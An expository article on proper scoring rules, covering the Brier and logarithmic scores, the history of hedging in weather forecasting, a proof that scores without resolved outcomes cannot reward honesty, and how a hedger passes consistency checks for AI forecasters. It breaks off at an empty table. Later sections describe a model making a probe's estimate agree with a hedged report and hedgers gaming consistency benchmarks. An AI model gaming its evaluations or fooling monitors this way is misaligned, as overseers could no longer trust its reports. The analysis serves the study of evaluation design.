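# Why proper scoring rules cannot penalize hedging without resolved outcomes

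## How does a proper scoring rule punish a retreat to 0.5?

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 0.8 chance of rain tomorrow. A scoring rule is a formula that grades forecasts against what happened. Meteorologists developed the first ones to check weather forecasts. Forecasting tournaments now use them to rank entrants, and statisticians use them to fit models that output probabilities. A scoring rule is proper, roughly, if forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they actually hold.

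The outcome of a question is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and a question is resolved once its outcome is known. A forecaster's belief is the probability they actually assign to the event. Hedging means reporting a probability closer to 0.5, or to some other safe default, than one's belief. A forecaster who reports 0.5 because they have no idea which way a question will go is not hedging. Meteorologists often use the word more broadly. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, apply it to any gap between belief and report, including exaggeration.

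A forecaster who believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8 might be tempted to report 0.5, because that report can never turn out badly wrong. Whether hedging this way helps the forecaster depends on the scoring rule.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome. With r for the report and y for the outcome, it is

(r − y)²

The Brier score is a loss that ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), so lower is better. A reported 0.8 probability of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry.

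The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A report of 0.8 scores −ln 0.8 = 0.223 if it rains. If it stays dry, the forecaster had given that result only 0.2, and the score is −ln 0.2 = 1.609. This loss has no ceiling. A forecaster who reports 1 for an event that then fails to occur gets an infinite loss. Both scores are in everyday use: Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the tournament site Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters with the Brier score and its counterpart Metaculus with the logarithmic one. (Some of the literature flips the sign and treats scores as rewards to maximize, but nothing of substance changes.)

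A report of 0.5 is the only one that gets the same score whether or not it rains. Its Brier score is 0.25 either way, because 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1, and its logarithmic score is 0.693 either way, so the forecaster knows the loss in advance. On a dry day, the Brier loss of 0.25 is less than the 0.64 for the honest report.

### What hedging costs on average

At the moment of choosing a report, the forecaster does not know whether it will rain. What the forecaster can work out is the expected loss: the loss in each case, weighted by how likely that case is. The weights come from the forecaster's own belief. For an honest report of 0.8 the expected Brier loss is

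0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

The hedged report has an expected loss of 0.25, since the loss is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Hedging therefore raises this forecaster's expected loss by 0.09 per question.

The same calculation works for any belief p and any report r. The event happens with probability p and brings a loss of (1 − r)². It fails to happen with probability 1 − p and brings a loss of r². So the expected loss is

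p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (p − r)² + p(1 − p)

Mitchell and Ferro give the middle expression in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, and completing the square yields the last one. The term p(1 − p) is the loss due to the event's uncertainty. It does not contain r, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The other term, (p − r)², is the loss added by misreporting. It is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, it is 0.3² = 0.09, as before.

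A score is strictly proper if its expected loss is lowest when, and only when, the report equals the belief. A score that is merely proper allows ties, so another report may do as well as the honest one in expectation, but none can do better.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. Its expected loss is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Subtracting the expected loss of the honest report leaves

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

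This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Like the squared gap, it is zero only when r = p. In the example the honest report has an expected loss of 0.500 and the hedged one 0.693, so hedging costs 0.193. (The two scores have different units, so 0.193 is not in any useful sense a heavier penalty than 0.09.)

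Both scores penalize small retreats only slightly. The expected Brier penalty is the square of the gap between belief and report, so a forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports 0.7 loses only 0.01 in expectation, a ninth of the loss from reporting 0.5. Someone who believes 0.6 and reports 0.5 also loses 0.01, or about 0.02 on the logarithmic score. The expected penalty is substantial only when the forecaster knows a good deal and withholds it.

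Strict propriety is a fairly special property, and some sensible-looking scores lack it. Absolute error, the plain distance between report and outcome, is the usual example. For a belief of 0.8 its expected value is

0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r = 0.8 − 0.6r

This keeps falling as r rises, so the best report is 1. Absolute error does punish a retreat to 0.5, which has an expected error of 0.5 against 0.32 for the honest report, but a false claim of certainty has an expected error of only 0.2. As Mitchell and Ferro show, a forecaster graded this way should report 1 for every belief above one half and 0 for every belief below it. At a belief of exactly 0.5, all reports do equally well. A score must therefore penalize exaggeration as well as hedging, so that the expected penalty is lowest when the report matches the belief.

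The table sets out the three scores for the same forecaster.

| Score | Report | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected loss at belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Brier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Logarithmic | 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
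| Absolute error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Absolute error | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

### A comparison, not a charge

The Brier score penalizes hedging only relative to the score that the forecaster could have expected from an honest report. Suppose that two forecasters both report 0.5 on the same question, one because they believe 0.5 and the other because they believe 0.8 and are hedging. Both receive 0.25 whatever the weather, so their scores don't distinguish them. The hedger's 0.09 penalty is the difference between that 0.25 and the 0.16 they could have expected from reporting 0.8.

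That difference shows up only over many resolved questions. Suppose a forecaster faces 100 questions, believes 0.8 on each, and 80 of the events occur. Honest reports receive a total penalty of 80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64 = 16, while reports of 0.5 receive 25. But if only 60 of the events occur, the penalty for honest reports rises to 28, which is worse than the penalty for hedging. The two penalties are equal when 65 events occur.

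Bad luck or overconfidence can push the results below that point. Even if the belief of 0.8 is right, the hedger outscores the honest forecaster on a single question one time in five. With ten independent questions the chance is about 12 percent, and with a hundred it is roughly one in 7,000. If the forecaster is overconfident, and events assigned 0.8 really happen 60 percent of the time, a retreat to 0.5 improves the score in the long run, though reporting 0.6 would improve it more. Honest forecasters can therefore score badly under a strictly proper rule, but given their own beliefs, they cannot expect to do better by reporting something else.

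The argument also assumes that forecasters want to minimize their expected loss, but in a contest they may want to win the prize instead. Many forecasting competitions add up each entrant's scores and give the prize to whoever has the best total. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that in such a contest, even with a proper scoring rule, the best forecaster can have reason to report more moderate probabilities, because doing so raises the chance of finishing first. This is true however many events there are, contrary to the usual view that entrants would be roughly honest if there were enough events.

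### Where the idea came from

Forecasters learned early that a poorly chosen score can favor a safe default over real information. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts, of which 96.6 percent were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996) recounts that within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

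Yet Finley did know something about when tornadoes were likely, since they followed 28 of his 100 forecasts of a tornado and only 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of none. The percentage of correct answers did not reflect that knowledge, partly because he had to answer yes or no. If he had instead given probabilities matching those frequencies, 0.28 when he forecast a tornado and a little under 0.01 otherwise, he would have had a Brier score of 0.0153, better than the 0.0182 for a constant forecast of zero. He could not have known the exact frequencies beforehand, but the comparison shows how a suitable score can reward partial knowledge when forecasts are given as probabilities.

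The modern treatment begins with *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the verification score than to analyze the weather. As a result, they issued forecasts that differed from what they thought would happen. Brier meant the squared score to remove that temptation.

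Brier's original version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the score used today for a yes-or-no event. In Brier's example, rain fell on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another could have done no better than to report 0.3 every time, which would have scored 0.42. The safe default in weather forecasting is thus usually the event's long-run frequency rather than 0.5, and justified departures from it improve the score. Brier's explicit warning, though, was about overconfidence. Brier wrote that forecasters who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them were fooling nobody but themselves.

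Others supplied the general theory. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition in 1956. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back to I. J. Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

In between, the question had become practical. The Weather Bureau made rain probabilities an official nationwide product in 1965, according to Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. Two years later Murphy and Edward Epstein published a short note on probability forecasts and hedging. Jolliffe's *Playing the score* quotes two statements from the note that seem to conflict. The first is that meteorologists should not hedge, because their probabilities should express their true beliefs. The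 second, which goes back to a panel discussion reported in 1952, is that meteorologists graded by a particular score can and should be expected to hedge if that improves the score. Both are reasonable, and they don't conflict when the score is strictly proper, because a forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs.

### Grading without outcomes

All of this assumes that the outcome eventually becomes known. Sometimes it becomes known too late to be useful, and sometimes nobody can say what the right answer was. AI researchers face both problems, and one response is label-free supervision, which means training or grading a model without the known correct answers (true labels) that a score would normally use. A common form is the consistency check, which tests whether a model's answers to related questions fit together. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency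 Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for models that may come to surpass people at a task, where human judgment is a poor substitute for the truth. In one example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and this is known before any match is played. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to forecasts about distant events, which matter greatly for decisions. A Brier score for such a forecast may be years away, but a consistency check gives a result at once. The paper's benchmark includes 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. The checks need only the model's own reports, so they contain nothing that corresponds to y in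 the Brier score.

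## Can a score that sees only the forecasts reward honest ones?

Consistency checks are one kind of score that uses only a forecaster's own reports. Others could reward confidence, stability over time, or agreement between rewordings of the same question. A short proof shows that, unlike the Brier score, no score of this kind can make the honest report the only best one.

### One question and no outcome

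Suppose the scorer never learns whether it rained, so the loss L(r) depends on the report r alone. The loss is the same whether or not it rains, so the expected loss for a forecaster with belief p is

pL(r) + (1 − p)L(r) = L(r)

and the belief has dropped out. A forecaster who believes 0.8 and one who believes 0.5 therefore choose from the same list of losses, and the reports that are best for one of them are best for the other. Strict propriety would require 0.8 to be the only best report for one forecaster and 0.5 to be the only best report for the other. No single list can do both.

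Honesty can still tie for best, but only if L is flat. A forecaster might believe any number between 0 and 1, so every number must tie for the lowest loss. A flat score is proper in the weak sense that allows ties, but it gives a forecaster who believes 0.8 no reason to say so.

If a loss L depends only on the report, any penalty for hedging falls equally on honest uncertainty. Suppose L is r(1 − r), the Brier loss that an honest forecaster reporting r would expect. A report of 0.8 then has a loss of 0.16 and a report of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, so a forecaster who believes 0.8 but reports 0.5 gets the familiar extra loss of 0.09. Someone who reports 0.5 because they honestly have no idea gets the same 0.25. A report of 1 has a loss of 0, so all forecasters can minimize their loss by claiming certainty, whatever they believe.

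The forecaster's attitude to risk doesn't matter either. The forecaster knows L(r) in advance, so anyone who prefers a smaller loss will choose from the same reports, those that minimize L(r).

### The general form of proper scores

Statisticians have a formula that describes every proper score, and it gives a second way to reach the same result. Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy with the first general characterization, for events with finitely many possible results. Hendrickson and Buehler extended it to probability densities in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave the complete version. Gneiting and Raftery also supply the rigorous proof of the finite case, which they name after McCarthy and Leonard Savage, who had called the 1971 version of the formula "figurative".

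For a yes-or-no event, the formula comes from plotting expected loss against the forecaster's belief p. For each report r, the expected loss pL(r, 1) + (1 − p)L(r, 0) is a straight line in p. A forecaster with belief p wants the report whose line is lowest at p, and H(p) is that lowest value. If the score is proper, the honest report reaches it, so H(p) is the expected loss of an honest forecaster.

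The lower edge of a collection of straight lines is always concave, meaning that it never bends upward. The line for report r touches this edge at p = r and never dips below it, so it is the tangent to H at that point. Its heights at p = 1 and p = 0 are the losses if it rains and if it stays dry. With y for the outcome, this gives

L(r, y) = H(r) + H′(r)(y − r)

where H′(r) is the slope of H at r. (If H has a corner there, any line that touches it from above will do.) The score is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave, with no straight stretches, because each tangent then touches the curve at a single point. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove this version for losses, with the sign of H reversed.

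The Brier score makes a good check. An honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is H(r) = r(1 − r), whose slope is 1 − 2r. Substituting these gives

r(1 − r) + (1 − 2r)(y − r) = r² − 2ry + y

which equals (r − y)², since y² = y when y is 0 or 1. At r = 0.8 the slope is −0.6, and at r = 0.5 it is zero. For the logarithmic score, H is the Shannon entropy, −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r), a standard measure of uncertainty.

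The slope H′(r) equals L(r, 1) − L(r, 0), the difference that rain makes to the forecaster's loss. It can be thought of as the size of a bet. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.8 is a bet of 0.6 on rain, and a report of 0.5 is no bet, so its loss is 0.25 whether or not it rains. In a strictly proper score, every report is a different bet, so the forecaster's choice of bet reveals their belief.

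Under some proper scores, different reports can amount to the same bet. Gneiting and Raftery's example is the zero-one score, which in its loss form is 0 if the result that the forecaster called more likely occurs and 1 if it does not (and one half for a report of 0.5). Here H is the smaller of r and 1 − r, so its graph consists of two straight pieces. A forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a loss of 0.2 from any report above one half, whether 0.6, 0.8 or 0.99, and a loss of 0.8 from any report below one half.

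If a score ignores whether it rains, H′(r) is zero for every report, so H is constant and L equals that constant. A constant function is concave but not strictly concave, so the score is proper, but every report gets the same loss.

### Many questions, random draws and long records

The argument also covers consistency checks, which grade several answers together. Suppose the forecaster reports on n events and the loss is L(r₁, …, rₙ), which can relate the answers in any way the scorer chooses. The forecaster's belief is now a joint probability distribution over every combination of outcomes. The loss is the same for each combination, so the expected loss is still L(r₁, …, rₙ), and the same sets of answers minimize it whatever the forecaster believes.

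Many questions do make one new thing possible, which is to penalize answers that no honest forecaster with coherent beliefs would give. Forecasts are coherent if they obey the laws of probability together. Suppose a forecaster answers two questions, one about rain and one about no rain. Coherent answers sum to 1, and for each such pair there is a possible belief that would make it honest. If honesty is to be at least tied for best, each of these pairs must have the lowest loss, so L must be flat over all of them. It may be higher elsewhere. A penalty on the distance between the sum and 1 meets this condition: it charges for answers of 0.8 and 0.4, but 0.8 and 0.2 cost the same as 0.5 and 0.5. (With real forecasters the hedge can do better than tie, since small random errors push honest answers off the line while a fixed 0.5 stays on it.)

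Such a penalty detects a real fault. Predd and colleagues prove that, under any continuous, strictly proper score, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower total loss however the events turn out. Under the Brier score, for example, forecasts of 0.8 for rain and 0.4 for no rain lose 0.20 in total if it rains and 1.00 if it stays dry. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 lose less in both cases, 0.18 and 0.98.

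The other half of their theorem is that no coherent forecast beats another coherent forecast in every case. Honest answers of 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for no rain lose 0.08 if it rains and 1.28 if it stays dry, while hedged answers of 0.5 for each lose 0.50 either way. The honest pair does better only if it rains, so ranking the two pairs requires some information about the weather.

Random draws don't change this. A scorer might toss a coin to decide which answers to check, or draw a different formula each day. The loss is then L(r, u), where u is the result of the draw. If u is independent of the rain and of what the forecaster knows about it, averaging over u leaves a function of r alone, and the original proof applies to that average. A scorer who instead checks whether the pavement is wet may be able to reward honesty, but that check gives information about the outcome.

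The flaw is hardest to see in scores that use a forecaster's whole record, because forecasters learn as they go. An honest forecaster who reports a 0.8 chance of rain in the morning will report 1 by evening if it has rained and 0 if it hasn't, so the last report seems to supply the missing outcome. If the penalty is the squared change from morning to evening, the honest forecaster loses 0.04 on a rainy day and 0.64 on a dry one, exactly as under the Brier score.

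But the forecaster also writes the evening report. Reporting 0.5 in both the morning and the evening incurs no loss, and the same is true of 0.8. More generally, a forecaster can produce the record with the lowest loss whatever they believe in the morning and whatever they see during the day, so no other way of reporting can have a lower expected loss. Honest reporting matches that expected loss only if every record an honest forecaster might produce has the same lowest loss.

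### What a reference signal must do

A strictly proper score needs something to compare the reports with. A reference signal is anything besides the forecaster's own reports that a score uses for this purpose, such as the outcome, a noisy label or another person's forecast. If z is the signal and the loss is L(r, z), a forecaster with belief p expects to lose

Σ Pr(z | p) L(r, z)

with the sum running over the possible values of z. The belief enters only through the probabilities Pr(z | p). If two beliefs imply the same probabilities for the signal, they imply the same expected loss for every report, and the original argument applies to that pair. A score can therefore be strictly proper only if different beliefs imply different distributions of the signal. A score without outcomes fails because its signal never varies.

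*Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) works out how much a limited signal can elicit. In one example, a regulator asks a drug company what fraction of patients a new drug helps. The company has run its own studies, which the regulator cannot monitor, and its belief is a distribution over possible fractions. The regulator can test the drug on only one random patient. Let x = 1 if the drug works on that patient and x = 0 if not. If the regulator pays 1 − (μ − x)² for a report of μ, the company maximizes its expected payment by reporting the average of its distribution.

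A payment based on one patient's outcome can elicit only a company's average estimate of the fraction of patients the drug helps. Suppose one company is sure the drug helps exactly half of patients, and another thinks it is equally likely to help everyone or no one. Both give the test patient a 0.5 chance of responding, so no payment based on that patient can separate them. With two patients, the first company puts the chance that both respond at 0.25, while the second puts it at 0.5. Azrieli and colleagues show that two trials are enough to elicit the variance as well as the average, but no finite number of trials will elicit the median or the most likely fraction.

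For a belief about a single yes-or-no event, the necessary condition is also sufficient if the signal z is yes-or-no and the scorer knows how the probability that z = 1 depends on the belief. Let q(p) be the probability that a forecaster with belief p gives to z = 1. The scorer converts the report r to q(r) and applies the Brier score, so the loss is (q(r) − z)². The forecaster's expected loss is lowest when q(r) = q(p). If no two beliefs share a value of q, this happens only when r = p.

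A faulty rain gauge shows how this works. Suppose that it misses one rainy day in ten and registers rain on two dry days in ten, and that its errors have nothing to do with the forecaster's information. Then

q(p) = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

A belief of 0.8 implies a 0.76 chance that the gauge reads "wet", and a belief of 0.5 implies 0.55. Hedging to 0.5 now raises the expected loss by (0.76 − 0.55)² = 0.044, about half of the 0.09 increase with a perfect gauge. The noise multiplies the penalty by the square of the slope, here 0.7² = 0.49, but the scorer can restore it by multiplying the loss by a constant. Azrieli and colleagues note that some kinds of noise don't impair incentives in this sense, though noise always makes it harder to learn from the data directly.

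The gauge becomes useless only when the slope is zero, which happens when its two error rates add up to 1. An early version of *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) states the condition this way. For example, a gauge that reads "wet" half the time regardless of the weather is useless because both error rates are 0.5. If a gauge is always wrong, both rates are 1, but it works perfectly as long as the scorer knows it is always wrong. In the published version, Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) correct for the known error rates so that a forecast receives, on average, the score it would have had against the truth.

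Events with more than two possible results require a more informative signal. If tomorrow may bring rain, snow or neither, a belief consists of two free numbers, and a gauge that reads only "wet" or "dry" supplies one. For signals that come from other participants, *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the general requirement as a rank condition. In a table with one row for each state of the world, listing how likely each combination of signals is in that state, no row can be a weighted combination of the others.

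### Information elicitation without verification

Economists and computer scientists call the problem of how to elicit honest reports when the outcome is unavailable "information elicitation without verification." In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen (2013) define it as a setting where participants don't care how their answers are used, so only the payment can motivate them. The payment cannot depend on the truth, only on what the participants report and what the person asking already knows about how the participants' information is related.

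The truth can also be missing for reasons other than delay. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, list cases with no objective answer, such as a product's quality, and cases where only the participants could reveal the answer, such as how often a machine breaks down for its owners. Sometimes the report itself influences the outcome. For example, an admissions committee member with an effective veto can always make a negative rating come true. Liu and colleagues add scientific studies that nobody ever tries to replicate. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, mention surveys that ask people about their own crimes.

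In these cases, researchers want a substitute for both the incentive to be honest and the measure of accuracy that a strictly proper score provides. Liu and colleagues stress the measure of accuracy, which ranks forecasters by how close their reports come to the true probabilities. Most proposals compare each participant's report with other participants' reports.

That comparison cannot work without further assumptions. Waggoner and Chen prove that if payments depend only on the reports, and not on how the participants' information is related, no mechanism makes truth-telling strictly best in every situation. In their proof, one participant is much better informed than the rest. For example, one forecaster might have seen the radar while the others know only how often it rains. The others give the same reports whether or not a storm is coming, so the first forecaster's payment varies only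 with that forecaster's own report, and the same report is best whatever the radar shows.

Kong and Schoenebeck find a related limit by swapping labels. Suppose all forecasters agree to report 0.2 when they believe 0.8, and to invert every other belief the same way. Their reports look exactly like those of honest forecasters in a place where the chances of wet and dry days are reversed. A payment rule designed without information about the local climate must pay the same in both places, so it cannot always pay more for honest reports than for inverted ones. Kong and Schoenebeck consider such schemes unnatural and risky for the participants, and settle for ruling out every other kind of lie. Their result still shows that the scorer needs at least enough information to tell forecasts from their inversions.

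### Judges, activations and flat rewards

AI developers often have one model grade another. The judge model marks a forecast without using the outcome, and it may well give an honest 0.8 a higher mark than a hedged 0.5. If the judge used only the number in the forecast, the mark would be some L(r), possibly with random noise, and the proof would still apply. A judge can do better than that only by using information it already has about the weather, which is a reference signal.

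How well this works depends on whether the judge knows more than the forecaster. If the loss is the squared distance between the report and the judge's own estimate, the forecaster does best by reporting what they expect that estimate to be on average. When the judge knows everything the forecaster knows and more, and reasons correctly from the same starting point, a forecaster who believes 0.8 expects the judge's estimate to average 0.8, so honesty is strictly best. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work that uses an unbiased stand-in for the truth in this way. But if the judge knows only that it rains on 30 percent of days, its estimate is 0.3 whatever the forecaster has seen, and the best report is 0.3. Miller and colleagues point to a similar hazard in offices, where subordinates say what they think the boss will say. Models that surpass their evaluators are in this second situation,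 because their judge knows less than they do.

A judge may also read the forecaster's reasons, but the forecaster writes those too, so they help only to the extent that the judge can check them against other information it has.

A scorer could also use evidence from inside the model. A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to estimate from them what the model believes. The scorer could then penalize the gap between that estimate and the report. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the estimate is a signal separate from the report, and it meets the condition above if its distribution varies with the belief in a known way. Establishing that relationship is hard and usually takes questions with known answers. Training against the probe may also change the activations along with the report. If the model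 can adjust both, it can satisfy the score by making the estimate and the report agree on 0.5. Even a perfect probe would reward the model only for reporting its belief and would not make that belief more accurate.

The last objection is that a tie does no harm. Miller and colleagues observe that unpaid raters are indifferent between all reports, so honesty is as good a choice for them as any other. Waggoner and Chen make the same point about paying everyone a constant amount. In AI training, the equivalent is giving every report the same reward, which does not push a model that already reports 0.8 toward a different number. The model keeps whatever habits it acquired in pretraining, the initial phase in which it learns to predict text, and these may be fairly honest. Pretraining typically uses a logarithmic score, with the actual next word as the outcome.

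So the impossibility result does not predict that models trained without outcomes will hedge, but it does imply that anything else in the reward, however small, can determine whether they do. For example, if human raters slightly dislike confident forecasts, this might add a penalty of 0.02 times the distance between the report and 0.5, which is 0.006 for a report of 0.8. Under the Brier score, the penalty moves the best report for a forecaster who believes 0.8 only to 0.79, because hedging further would lose more in accuracy than it gained from the smaller penalty. The best report moves to 0.5 under a flat score, since nothing offsets the penalty.

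## Which hedged forecasts pass consistency checks?

A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question passes most of the published consistency checks. A forecaster who starts from 0.5 and adjusts for words such as "both" and "either" can pass all of them.

### The checks

Fluri and colleagues tested language models with four checks. The negation check asks for the probability that an event happens and, separately, the probability that it does not. The two answers should sum to 1. The paraphrase check asks about one event in several wordings, which should all get the same answer. The Bayes' rule check asks about two events, and about each one on the condition that the other happens. The answers should satisfy

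Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A)

because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. The last check, monotonicity, covers quantities that can move in only one direction. Forecasts of the men's 100-meter world record, for example, should not get slower from one year to the next.

A forecaster who always answers 0.5 passes the first three checks. Repeating today's record for every future year is enough to pass the monotonicity check. Real models do worse than these simple strategies. For example, on a violation scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored above 0.2 in 10.9 percent of cases on the negation check and 58.8 percent on the Bayes' rule check.

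Paleka and colleagues use ten checks. The table lists them with the results for a forecaster who always reports 0.5. The last column gives the results for a second kind of hedge, explained below.

| Check | Rule | 0.5 throughout | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Pr(A) = Pr(A reworded) | 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Consequence | Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) if A implies B | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 |
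| And | Pr(A and B) is at most the smaller of Pr(A) and Pr(B), and at least Pr(A) + Pr(B) − 1 | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5 |
| Or | Pr(A or B) is at least the larger of Pr(A) and Pr(B), and at most their sum | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1 |
| And-or | Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B) | 1 = 1 | 1 = 0.75 + 0.25 |
| But | Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B but not A) | **0.5 ≠ 1** | 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 |
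| Conditional | Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) | **0.25 ≠ 0.5** | 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Chained conditional | Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) × Pr(C given A and B) = Pr(A, B and C) | **0.125 ≠ 0.5** | 0.125 = 0.125 |
| Expected evidence | Pr(A) = Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) + Pr(A given not B) × Pr(not B) | 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 = 0.5 |

The constant forecast of 0.5 passes seven checks and fails three. It passes the expected evidence check, which requires today's forecast to equal the average of the forecasts one would make after learning whether B is true, because learning about B never changes the forecast. It fails the "but" check because "A" and "B but not A" cannot both happen, so their probabilities should add up to that of "A or B", but here they add up to 1 instead of 0.5. It fails the two conditional checks because multiplying a 0.5 chance of one event by a 0.5 chance of a second event given the first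 yields a 0.25 chance of both, not 0.5.

### Measuring a violation by arbitrage

Real forecasts almost never satisfy these equations exactly, so a scorer needs to measure how badly they fail. Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculate how much a trader could earn by arbitrage, meaning trades that make a profit however the events turn out.

The trades take place with a logarithmic market maker, an automated dealer that lets a trader move the price of an event. A trader who moves the price from a to x receives ln(x/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − x)/(1 − a)) if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss. Each amount equals the improvement in the logarithmic score from replacing a forecast of a with a forecast of x.

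For the negation check, suppose the forecaster gives a to an event and b to its negation. The trader moves the two prices to x and 1 − x, which sum to 1. The profit over both markets is

ln(x/a) + ln(x/(1 − b)) if the event happens

ln((1 − x)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − x)/b) if it does not

Raising x increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the trader secures the largest guaranteed profit by making them equal. Solving for x and substituting it back gives

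V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If b = 1 − a, the two square roots are a and 1 − a, which sum to 1, so V is zero. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give a V of about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for failing a check at 0.01, which they compare to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110 percent chance of winning a presidential election.

A benchmark that includes the conditional and "but" checks will easily detect a forecaster who says 0.5 to everything. By the same method, V for this forecaster is 0.069 on the conditional check, about seven times the threshold. On the "but" check V is 0.170, which the trader earns by moving the prices of "A" and "B but not A" to one third each and the price of "A or B" to two thirds.

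### Hedging with fair coins

The hedger can repair these failures without learning anything about the events, by treating each basic event as the toss of a separate fair coin. Two coins both land heads a quarter of the time, and at least one lands heads three quarters of the time, so the hedger reports 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.25 for "A and B" and 0.75 for "A or B". The conditional probabilities stay at 0.5 because the tosses are independent. These reports pass all ten checks.

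In the benchmark of Paleka and colleagues, the hedger can usually tell from a question's wording which answer to give. One question asks whether both a US federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management and a nationwide AI policy in Canada will come about before 2028. The hedger sees the word "both" and answers 0.25. If a question is negated or reworded, the hedger still answers 0.5. For the consequence check, where A implies B, the hedger can also answer 0.5 to both questions, as if A and B were the same event.

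A more thorough hedger would list every logically possible combination of events and give each equal weight. If A implies B, there are three combinations (both, B alone, neither), so A gets 1/3 and B gets 2/3. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) checked two models on items with three mutually exclusive labels. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. A forecaster who always answers 1/3 to the first question and 2/3 to the other two passes all these checks without reading the item.

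Paleka and colleagues note that answering 0.5 to every question passes the paraphrase, negation and expected evidence checks, but they expect a wide variety of checks to be difficult to pass without a consistent model of the world. The fair-coin hedger has such a model, though it contains no information. The hedger's reports come from an ordinary probability distribution, so they satisfy every rule that all such distributions satisfy. Adding more checks therefore does not help, and neither does using an adversary to search for checks the forecaster will fail, as they suggest. The impossibility proof applies because someone could honestly believe the hedger's reports.

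### What coherence guarantees

Coherence protects a forecaster from bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives rain a 0.9 chance and no rain a 0.3 chance, and will trade at those prices. A bettor can sell them one ticket for 0.9 that pays 1 if it rains, and another for 0.3 that pays 1 if it stays dry. The bettor collects 1.2 and pays out 1 whether or not it rains. Bruno de Finetti proved that such a bet exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the size of the best such bet as a training penalty for language models, but warns that a coherent model's probabilities could still be arbitrary.

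De Finetti also proved that, under the Brier score, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent replacement that scores better whatever happens. Predd and colleagues later generalized this result. The table gives two examples. The last column shows the total loss that the forecaster with a belief of 0.8 would expect.

| Reports for rain and no rain | Total Brier loss if it rains | Total Brier loss if it stays dry | Expected total at belief 0.8 |
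|---|---|---|---|
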